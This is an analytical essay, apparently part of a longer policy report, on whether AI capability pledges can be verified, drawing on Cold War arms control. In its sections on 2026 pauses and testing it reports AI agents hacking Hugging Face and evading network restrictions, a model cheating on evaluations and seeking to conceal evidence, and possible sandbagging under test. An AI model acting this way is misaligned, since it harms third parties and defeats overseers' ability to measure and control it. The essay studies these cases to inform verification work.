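Legal force seems to have made agreements harder to leave. In 1986 the White House accused the Soviet Union of breaking two agreements in important ways. It said that the radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which was legally in force, and that the SS-25 missile violated the political commitment to SALT II. Reagan ended the US commitment to SALT II with an announcement. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002, when it left after giving the six months' notice that the text required. The Soviet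 Union had by then admitted that the radar was illegal. There were other reasons to keep the ABM Treaty, including strong support in Congress and among allies, so legal force can explain only part of the difference.

Some obligations also took effect only with ratification. The Soviet Union never had to make the cuts in SALT II, and neither side had to hand over the calibration data promised in 1974. Governments that follow a treaty before it is ratified tend to observe its prohibitions, but they are less likely to take the actions it requires, such as destroying launchers or admitting inspectors. Those actions often make it possible to check compliance with the prohibitions.

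Inspectors were absent from Russia after 2020 despite a binding duty to admit them, while Soviet scientists let Americans into Semipalatinsk two years before the test ban came into force. In both cases, access depended on whether the host government wanted its rival to know the truth. Gorbachev had good reason to want that in 1988, because the Soviet Union was probably keeping to the limit but had been accused of breaking it.

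## What governments and AI developers have pledged so far

Governments and AI companies have promised less about AI than the superpowers did about bombers and nuclear tests. As of late November 2026, none of their main pledges set a numerical limit on what a model may do or how fast models may improve. The United States and China had loosely agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and to warn each other about accidents. American developers had promised to monitor their models and let outsiders check the monitoring. Two companies came closest to a capability cap by promising to stop work on a model if their safeguards didn't keep up with its capabilities, but one had already withdrawn its promise.

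### Human control of weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House recorded this in its written account. The pledge restricts only how AI is used, so either country could honor it while building military AI, however powerful.

The statement probably required little of either side. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already said that a human would stay "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government might be tempted to break the promise in a crisis, if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order a reply. Its rival would have trouble finding out, because launch procedures are very secret and a missile looks the same from space whether an officer or a program controls it. If a breach were discovered, it would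 damage relations, but the statement set no penalty.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a television interview on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen the day before, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would violate the first version but probably not the second.

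No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Trump, Xi and Putin issued a four-point joint declaration the same day, and its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. In the Chinese account of the bilateral meeting, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control, which is more general than the rule Bessent described. In the Backfire case, Brezhnev handed over a written statement, and Carter made him confirm a number.

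TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which actions are "major" and how much a human must do. Deciding how much a human must do may be harder. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is still formally involved in the decision, and an outside observer could hardly tell how much thought the officer gave it.

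The United States is meanwhile expanding its use of military AI. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Such a command could still leave the important decisions to people, so the plan does not break the understanding. Frudd also mentions two Senate bills introduced in June that aim to preserve human judgment in the American military. Congress had not passed them by late November. If it did, American officers would have legal reasons to keep a human involved, whatever the two presidents meant in Shenzhen.

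### Promises to talk and to warn

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to make it a standing dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua announced in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same, but the United States promises another exchange "by November 2026" and China promises one "in November 2026". The governments also use different names for the dialogue, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) gives the American name.

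Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, and that either country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of talks, and the next was set for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an outcome.

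It is easy to check whether officials held a meeting, but much harder to check a promise to warn about serious incidents, because the two governments have not said publicly what counts as serious. They also have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An American official could call this a serious incident that Beijing ought to hear about, or a matter between two American companies.

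A government that keeps quiet about an incident risks exposure only if the other government learns of it independently. The other government is likely to find out if a runaway model attacks computers in its country, but unlikely to if the accident stays inside one laboratory. The channel is therefore most dependable for incidents that the other side would probably notice anyway. It could still be useful in those cases, because a prompt explanation might stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

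This bargain covers less than Daley's exchange of advance warnings about large training runs. The two sides use the incident channel to report trouble after it starts, so neither learns from it about a powerful model that works as intended.

The United States restricts which chips Chinese buyers can have. Of the limits between the two countries, this is the easiest to express in numbers, but China has not agreed to it. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could buy under licence in November, The Straits Times reports. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

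The United States and China have made no pledge to each other about the pace of AI development, and their leaders' public remarks suggest why. Bessent said the United States was ahead in AI and "must stay ahead". Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this would be strongly tempted to cheat on a pledge about pace, even if it thought its rival would probably notice. Politicians may exaggerate the stakes, but a Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American pledge would have to take such remarks seriously. Trump also said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so he may see room for limits that preserve the American lead.

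### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The one-page accord is not legally enforceable, though it allows for its measures to become law later, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

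The accord calls for checks at four levels. A company monitors its own models for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team tests whether this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. A committee of independent board members receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

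None of this limits what a model can do. A company could find that its new model was extremely good at hacking, record this properly, tell its board and still release the model. The accord mostly covers procedure and internal disclosure, since the auditor's findings go to the board committee. It does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies also signed before the government had defined super intelligence. An executive order issued the same day gave it 60 days to propose a federal definition.

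Outsiders can see whether a company has appointed a committee and hired an auditor, but they can't easily tell whether the auditor had enough access or whether the company chose one that asks few questions. The promise that models will not break into other systems is different because a victim may notice a breach before the developer does, though without knowing who is responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

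A company that ignored the accord would risk bad publicity and perhaps regulation. American law also forbids companies to deceive their customers, which could apply if a company publicly claimed to run checks that it didn't run. But much of the accord is vague, so it would be hard to prove in court that a company had broken its promises.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If its models reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release. This was a conditional capability cap, since it allowed a model of any power as long as the required safeguards were in place.

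The promise set no numerical limit comparable to thirty bombers a year. The levels described what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon, and Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached a level. Its staff were the most likely to notice a breach, which would mainly have damaged the company's reputation.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy relies more on publishing safety plans and risk reports.

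This argument has some merit. Unlike the mutual restraint Schelling described, Anthropic's original promise did not depend on what anyone else did, and a company that stops on its own gets nothing in return if its rivals continue. But competition in this industry was predictable, and Anthropic had presumably considered it when it made the promise in 2023. The revised commitment applies only when Anthropic is well ahead, which is when a pause would hurt it least. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because the size of a lead depends on models that other companies have not released.

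Anthropic openly withdrew from its earlier policy rather than secretly breaching it. Critics could compare the old and new versions and object, much as they could when Reagan announced that he would no longer observe the SALT limits. Unlike a state leaving a treaty, though, the company did not have to give advance notice.

### Proposals to slow down together

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed about pacing the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

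An evaluator based inside a company is the closest thing in these pledges to an arms inspector. Outsiders could learn something just from whether the company let the evaluator stay, though how the evaluator would test a model is a separate problem. If the company withdrew access, an evaluator free to speak could say so publicly, as American officials did when Russia refused inspections. The arrangement would be much less useful if the company could dismiss evaluators quietly or require them to keep quiet.

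Coordination on the pace of AI development is so far only a proposal. Amodei and Altman have not agreed on a rate of progress or on a test to measure it. They made matching commitments on evaluators, which require a company to give up some privacy and do some extra work but need not slow its development. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied a few days later that the industry did not need to slow down. Even willing companies might run into competition law, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

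### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back work several times in 2026, but it had promised only some of this restraint in advance. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of any model that reached a level of danger called "Critical" until it had specified suitable safeguards. Like Anthropic's original policy, this was a conditional cap.

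The rule was tested in August. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attack, Reuters reported. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing a version that refused advanced requests for help with hacking.

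OpenAI appears to have kept this pledge when it was inconvenient, though only partly. It paused only some of the work on Astra, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the start of the release.

Developers have also paused work when no clear promise required it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, one of its agents got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned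 for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within users' limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

These decisions probably delayed the companies and cost them money, so they are better evidence of restraint than signing a pledge at the White House. They are weaker evidence that a company will keep its promises, because the companies had not promised to take these steps. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since its agents had attacked another company and another such incident could have brought lawsuits or new laws. George H. W. Bush also had his own reasons to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, and he did withdraw them, but this kind of restraint lasts only while the reasons for it still apply.

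The public knows about the pauses mainly because the companies announced them. If OpenAI had quietly resumed training a week early, its staff and perhaps its computing supplier would have known, but a rival or a foreign government might not have.

| Pledge | What it limits | Measurable quantity | Who might notice a breach | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Use | None | Spies or defectors | Diplomatic |
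| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Use | None, and no published text | Spies or defectors | Diplomatic |
| US–China incident channel | Disclosure | None for warnings | The other state, if it learns of the incident itself | Diplomatic |
| White House accord | Disclosure and procedure | None | Auditors, board members, victims of hacking | Reputation, perhaps regulation |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–26 | Capability | Levels that Anthropic judged | Staff | Reputation |
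| OpenAI's rule on Critical models | Capability | A level that OpenAI judges | Staff | Reputation |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Disclosure | Whether they have access | The evaluators | Reputation |

### Whether a company can promise for its country

Brezhnev could make commitments for both the Kazan factory that built the Backfire and the air force that flew it, but no American has comparable authority over AI. A president who promised Beijing that no American model would exceed a certain level of capability would need a law to make companies comply. A company can promise to limit its own models, but it doesn't control what its competitors or the Pentagon do.

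Companies can make pledges quickly, which is an advantage over treaties. Altman matched Amodei's commitment within days, whereas the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was not ratified for sixteen years. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, which in four years went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

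Promises are also easier to enforce against a company than against a state, at least in principle. A company's own government can inspect it, fine it or shut it down, but no state can do that to a rival power without a fight. But the company's government has to want to enforce the promise. Bessent told his interviewer that the best defence against Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. An administration with that view might welcome a company's promise to test its models carefully, but would probably be less receptive to a promise to fall behind.

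A pause at OpenAI gives the Chinese government little evidence of what the United States will do. Another American company may take the lead in the meantime, and China has no agreement to cite if OpenAI resumes. All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, so the US government is in much the same position with Chinese developers. A pause may still show a foreign government that a company can stop large-scale training and survive commercially, which would make a future agreement seem more workable.

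A government could join the two kinds of pledge by writing a company's promise into law and then offering it to a rival as a national commitment. The accord allows for the first step, since it provides that its measures may become law. But those measures would require companies to monitor and report on their models, so even as law they would not give Washington a limit on capability or pace that it could offer Beijing.

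## Whether a pledge about model capability can be checked

Suppose a government went further than any AI pledge of 2026 and promised that no model in its country would score above an agreed level on an agreed test. To check this, a rival would have to find out which models exist, get access to them, choose tests, get each model to perform at its best, and start again whenever somebody found a better way to use the models. A breach could go unnoticed at any of these steps.

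### Finding the right model

Outsiders could see Backfire bombers on open airfields, but an AI model is a file in a data centre, and they usually learn of it when its developer announces it. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra inside the company before releasing it on 17 November 2026. During that period of internal use, a verifier who relied on public announcements would not have known there was a model to test.

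A developer also has several versions of each model, because it saves copies during training and usually trains the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. A verifier who asks the public version of GPT-6 Astra for help with an advanced cyber attack will mostly learn that it refuses, but a capability cap concerns what the model could do if it didn't refuse. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had better access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals, and let the testers read the model's raw reasoning.

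METR used the model through an API, which lets an outside program send text to the developer's computers and receive the replies. Examining a model this way works if the developer is honest. A government that wanted to cheat could connect the examiner to a weaker model, and the examiner could not reliably tell from the replies.

### Why a test shows a floor

A test, like an arms inspection, can prove a breach more easily than compliance. If a cap forbids any model able to complete more than half of a set of hacking tasks, a model that completes 60 per cent exceeds the cap. A model that completes 30 per cent may still be able to complete more than half, because a test score is only a lower bound on ability.

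A language model needs software called a harness to take a test with many steps. The harness describes the situation to the model, carries out the action the model chooses, and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing the number of actions a player takes with the number people take. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, and OpenAI's staff looked at its attempts to find out why.

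The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with a summary. Without any retraining, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

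OpenAI looked for the fault because it wanted a higher score. A developer under a capability cap would want a lower score, so it would have no reason to tell the verifier that the harness was holding its model back. The verifier would have to discover this alone, although the developer knows the model far better.

A model may also underperform in testing, for instance because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

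Even the floor is reliable only if the model used the skill being tested to get its score. A developer can train a model to do well on particular tests, and a model can cheat. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A verifier who counted this as a success would credit the model with a skill it had not shown, and might wrongly accuse its owner of a breach.

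### One model, several results

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses when the model launched in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and leaves the model to keep its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long records. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

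| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a pledge had capped models at 80 per cent on this test, Astra would have complied on one harness and broken the cap on the other, on the same day. Its results on the Standard harness also vary a good deal with reasoning effort, and it even did better with no reasoning than with a little. A verifier who could run the test only once might have reported 17.5 per cent.

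ARC Prize considers both results valid because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other harness shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. The second measurement matters more for a capability cap, since anyone who wants to misuse a model will use the best tools available. But those tools belong to the party being inspected. The Adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, so a verifier who used it would depend on OpenAI's own software to test the company's model.

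Comparisons between models can also easily mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The improvement on that harness is still enormous, but anyone who used the reported comparison to check a pledge about pace would have overstated it by 37 percentage points.

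Rival governments could argue for months about the details of a capability test. In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two models ran at different effort settings. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had left out nine tasks on which another model had replaced Fable.

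METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. When METR counted each attempt to cheat as a failure, its usual rule, the horizon was 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

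Under a cap of 24 hours, the first figure would mean compliance and the other two a breach. The 71-hour estimate also has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The interval is this wide because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even before that exclusion, only five of the 228 tasks in the test were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported.

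METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capability. This was reasonable for judging a new product, but a rival government could hardly use either source to check a pledge. The scores would come from the party it was checking. The trend wouldn't help it check a pace pledge, because it would need to know whether the other side had slowed down from that trend.

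The Backfire dispute showed that an aircraft's range also depends on conditions. But the highest American estimate of the bomber's range was about one and a half times the lowest, while METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 24 times the lowest. Engineers can also calculate how much range a bomber loses by flying low or carrying more weight, whereas nobody has a formula for converting a score on one harness into a score on another.

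Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think the methods researchers are developing to work out what a model can do from its internal calculations are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors had such evidence under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but had different arrangements of warheads, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Any trained expert could check the reading against an objective standard.

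Negotiators could make the pledge easier to check by writing the test conditions into it, as they might specify a bomber's altitude and load. Both sides would then get roughly the same score from the same model. But the score would only measure what the model does in that harness, and the owner would be free to use a better harness afterwards.

### Testing again as tools improve

If a pledge in June had capped models at 30 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol would have complied, with a score of 13.3 per cent. With the new settings OpenAI published at the end of July, the same model would have exceeded the cap. The Soviet Union had to rebuild the Backfire to give it more range, whereas a model can exceed a cap because somebody, perhaps in another country, has improved the software around it.

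The pledge would have to specify who is responsible for capability gained after a model's release. If the cap covers whatever anyone later achieves with the model, a developer cannot know at release whether the model will stay within the limit. If the cap covers only the methods known at the time of the test, the limit weakens as methods improve. A sensible compromise would require a safety margin at the first test and further tests at fixed intervals. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, though a threefold margin would have been just enough in this case.

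Repeating tests is not very expensive for a government. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $360,000 in total. But a verifier would need many kinds of test and would have to repeat them on both old and new models.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so the test could hardly distinguish it from a model with no ability. Less than five months after GPT-5.5's release, Astra reached 99.9 per cent on the other harness, leaving a better model almost no room to score higher there. Verifiers therefore need a supply of new, harder tests and a way to compare their results with those of the old ones.

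### A pledge of seven points a year

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to make such comparisons. It combines many tests into a single score, on a different scale from the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its method comes from school examinations, where examiners may need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

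*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from published results, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. An earlier estimate was about 15 points. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

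In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a score of 162.5. If the United States and China promised to hold growth in the top score to 7 points a year from that level, about half the recent pace, the best model a year later could score up to 169.5. At the recent pace, it would score 176.5.

A model's score on this index can change after it is published. One edition put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, and the September 2026 edition put it at 153.06. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that new results can shift a model's score even when its own data have not changed, because Epoch fits all the models together. One model is weak evidence of how large these shifts usually are, but suppose they are about one point.

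A country that ignored the pledge would be 7 points over the limit after a year, so an error of one point would hide the breach for only about the first seven weeks. A country that cheated less, by raising capability 8 points a year, could stay within the error for the full year.

The statistical uncertainty is larger than these revisions. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3.2 points either way. Growth is the difference between two scores, so if their errors are independent, its uncertainty is 3.2 × √2, or about 4.5 points. That is probably too high, because the same tests contribute to both scores and some of the errors should cancel. The table shows how long a breach would take to exceed each margin.

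| Actual growth per year | Excess after one year | Time to exceed a 1-point error | Time to exceed a 4.5-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 1 point | 12 months | 4½ years |
| 9 points | 2 points | 6 months | 27 months |
| 10.5 points | 3.5 points | 3½ months | 15 months |
| 14 points | 7 points | 7 weeks | 8 months |

Verifiers could use the index to detect a large breach within a year, even with the wider margin. Small breaches would take longer to detect, but verifiers would eventually catch them because the excess keeps growing while the error stays about the same size.

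The two sides would need to measure over a long period, because progress comes in jumps. Between 5 March and 23 April 2026 the best score rose by 3.2 points, a rate of more than 23 points a year. After Claude Fable 5 came out in June, no model beat it for twelve weeks. If the two sides judged growth every two months, they would make false accusations in some periods and miss real breaches in others.

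Tests that have become too easy would cause more trouble than the statistics. Epoch rates the original ARC-AGI test at a difficulty of 145.4, with a = 0.21. By the formula, after a year a model that kept the pledge should score 99.4 per cent on this test and a model that broke the pledge by 7 points should score 99.9, a difference too small for a verifier to base an accusation on. On a new test with a difficulty of 170 and the same a, the two models would score about 47 and 80 per cent. The parties would have to keep adding such tests, and each time Epoch would have to estimate everything again, including the starting score.

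They could also disagree about test conditions. If ARC-AGI-3 separates models as sharply as the original test does, the two settings that OpenAI changed were worth about 6.7 points to GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, almost a full year's allowance. The effect on the whole index would be much smaller, because it includes many other tests. But the same change might raise scores on other long tasks, and testers often do not report their settings. Epoch AI has found that its results differ from other people's, and it attributes this to the settings.

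Finally, the index measures general ability. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. A country could therefore keep a pledge about the index while building a model that was good mainly at hacking. If hacking is the worry, the pledge would need a separate limit on hacking ability.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these calculations assume that the verifier has tested the best model. Epoch can rate a model only if it has at least four usable test results, so most of the models it rates are ones that developers have released or let others test. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can keep using a model after cancelling its release.

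Suppose a developer releases models that improve by exactly 7 points a year and keeps others private that improve by 14. After two years, its private models are 14 points ahead of its public ones, equal to a year of progress at the old pace. Because every released model complies with the pledge, Epoch would find perfect compliance even if it could measure capability without error.

In the repeated game, the chance of detecting a breach is roughly the chance of learning that the model exists, times the chance of getting to test it, times the chance that the test reveals the breach. If the verifier learns of one hidden model in ten, can always test it and never misses a breach, the result is 10 per cent, just short of the 11 per cent needed in the easiest of the earlier examples. If it instead learns of half the models and its test misses half of all breaches, the result is 25 per cent. Verifiers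 would therefore gain more from better ways to find models than from more precise tests. The calculation slightly overstates how much a refused test reduces the chance of detection, because the refusal also gives the rival a reason for suspicion, as Russia's refusal of inspections did under New START.

A pledge could cover only released models. Outsiders could check such a pledge fairly well, and it would make sense if the danger came from what the public could do with a model. It would do almost nothing to address the fear that a rival's army or intelligence service will secretly use a powerful model. Compute accounting could help by revealing a large training run that led to no released model, but it would not show what the unreleased model can do.

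### Evaluators inside laboratories

An evaluator who works inside a company has a better chance of learning about unreleased models. The evaluator could ask for a list of training runs, compare it with the models the staff are using, and choose which version to test. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit such evaluators.

METR's report shows why testing from outside is not enough. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI caught these incidents. It would worry more if later models seemed to behave better, because training might only have taught them to avoid getting caught. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't settle whether this has happened, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

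METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A foreign government could not accept such terms, because its inspectors would need approval from the party they were accusing before they could report their findings.

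Evaluators also see only the laboratories that admit them. A state could let them into its best-known companies while training the forbidden model at a military site.

### Interviews, informants and spies

Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. Both have long been used in other fields, and they can reveal almost anything that people know, including whether a model exists and how well it did in private tests. Inspectors can question several employees separately and see whether their accounts agree.

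The chance that someone reveals a hidden model depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one talks that year is 39 per cent. If only 20 know, it is 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the chances would not be independent in a police state, where the same fear would keep everyone quiet. Still, a large commercial laboratory would probably find it harder to keep a model secret than a small military team would.

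A hostile government can refuse interviews or coach the people it sends to them, but it is harder for it to prevent an employee from defecting or secretly contacting a foreign embassy. Whistleblowers can therefore help even without the state's consent, though nobody can count on one coming forward.

Espionage also does not require the other side's consent. Baker and colleagues included it among their six layers of verification for the same sort of agreement. A country's intelligence services might intercept a laboratory's messages or recruit someone who has seen the test results. If they stole the model itself, they could test it under any conditions they chose, which would solve the problem of access. However, Scher and Thiergart want developers, for good reasons, to start securing their models against theft early, and better security would reduce what a rival could learn through espionage.

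### Testing without handing over the model

Governments that agree to tests will not want to give each other their models, and the examiner will not want to reveal its questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved software and hides its data even from the machine's owner. Both sides would first approve the testing program. The developer would then load its model and the examiner its questions, and only the agreed results would come out.

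The chip could also produce a digital fingerprint of the model. If the developer's everyday service ran in the same kind of environment, the examiner could compare fingerprints to confirm that the model it tested was the one in use. This would reveal a swapped model, but it would not detect a second model running on chips outside the system, because those chips would not produce a fingerprint.

Nvidia already sells AI chips with this sort of protection. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of secure testing to be available soon, but thought existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. The state would have the chips in its own building and could spend as long as it liked attacking them.

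Secrecy also makes models harder to test well. METR discovered the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol because it could examine what the model had done. An examiner who received only a score could not have told whether 11 hours or 270 hours was closer to the truth. Getting a model's best performance also takes repeated experiments with the harness, and under this arrangement both governments would have to approve each new version of it. The governments could let the examiner see more, but that would reveal more about the developer's model.

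Scher and Thiergart also mention that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine the model in private and report only its conclusion. For example, it could check the record of a test for cheating without showing the record to anyone. They say this would need favourable developments in AI technology. Each government would also have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the examining system.

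| Method | Position in late 2026 | Use against an uncooperative state |
|---|---|---|
| Tests through an API | Exist, on terms agreed with the developer | None for models the state does not offer |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Promised by two American companies | None, because the state can refuse entry |
| Interviews | Familiar from other inspections | Little, because the state can refuse or coach staff |
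| Whistleblowers | Possible now, at their own risk | Some, but unpredictable |
| Intelligence gathering | Exists | The most dependable, though better at finding sites than measuring models |
| Secure testing on protected chips | Basic hardware exists | None without access to the right model |

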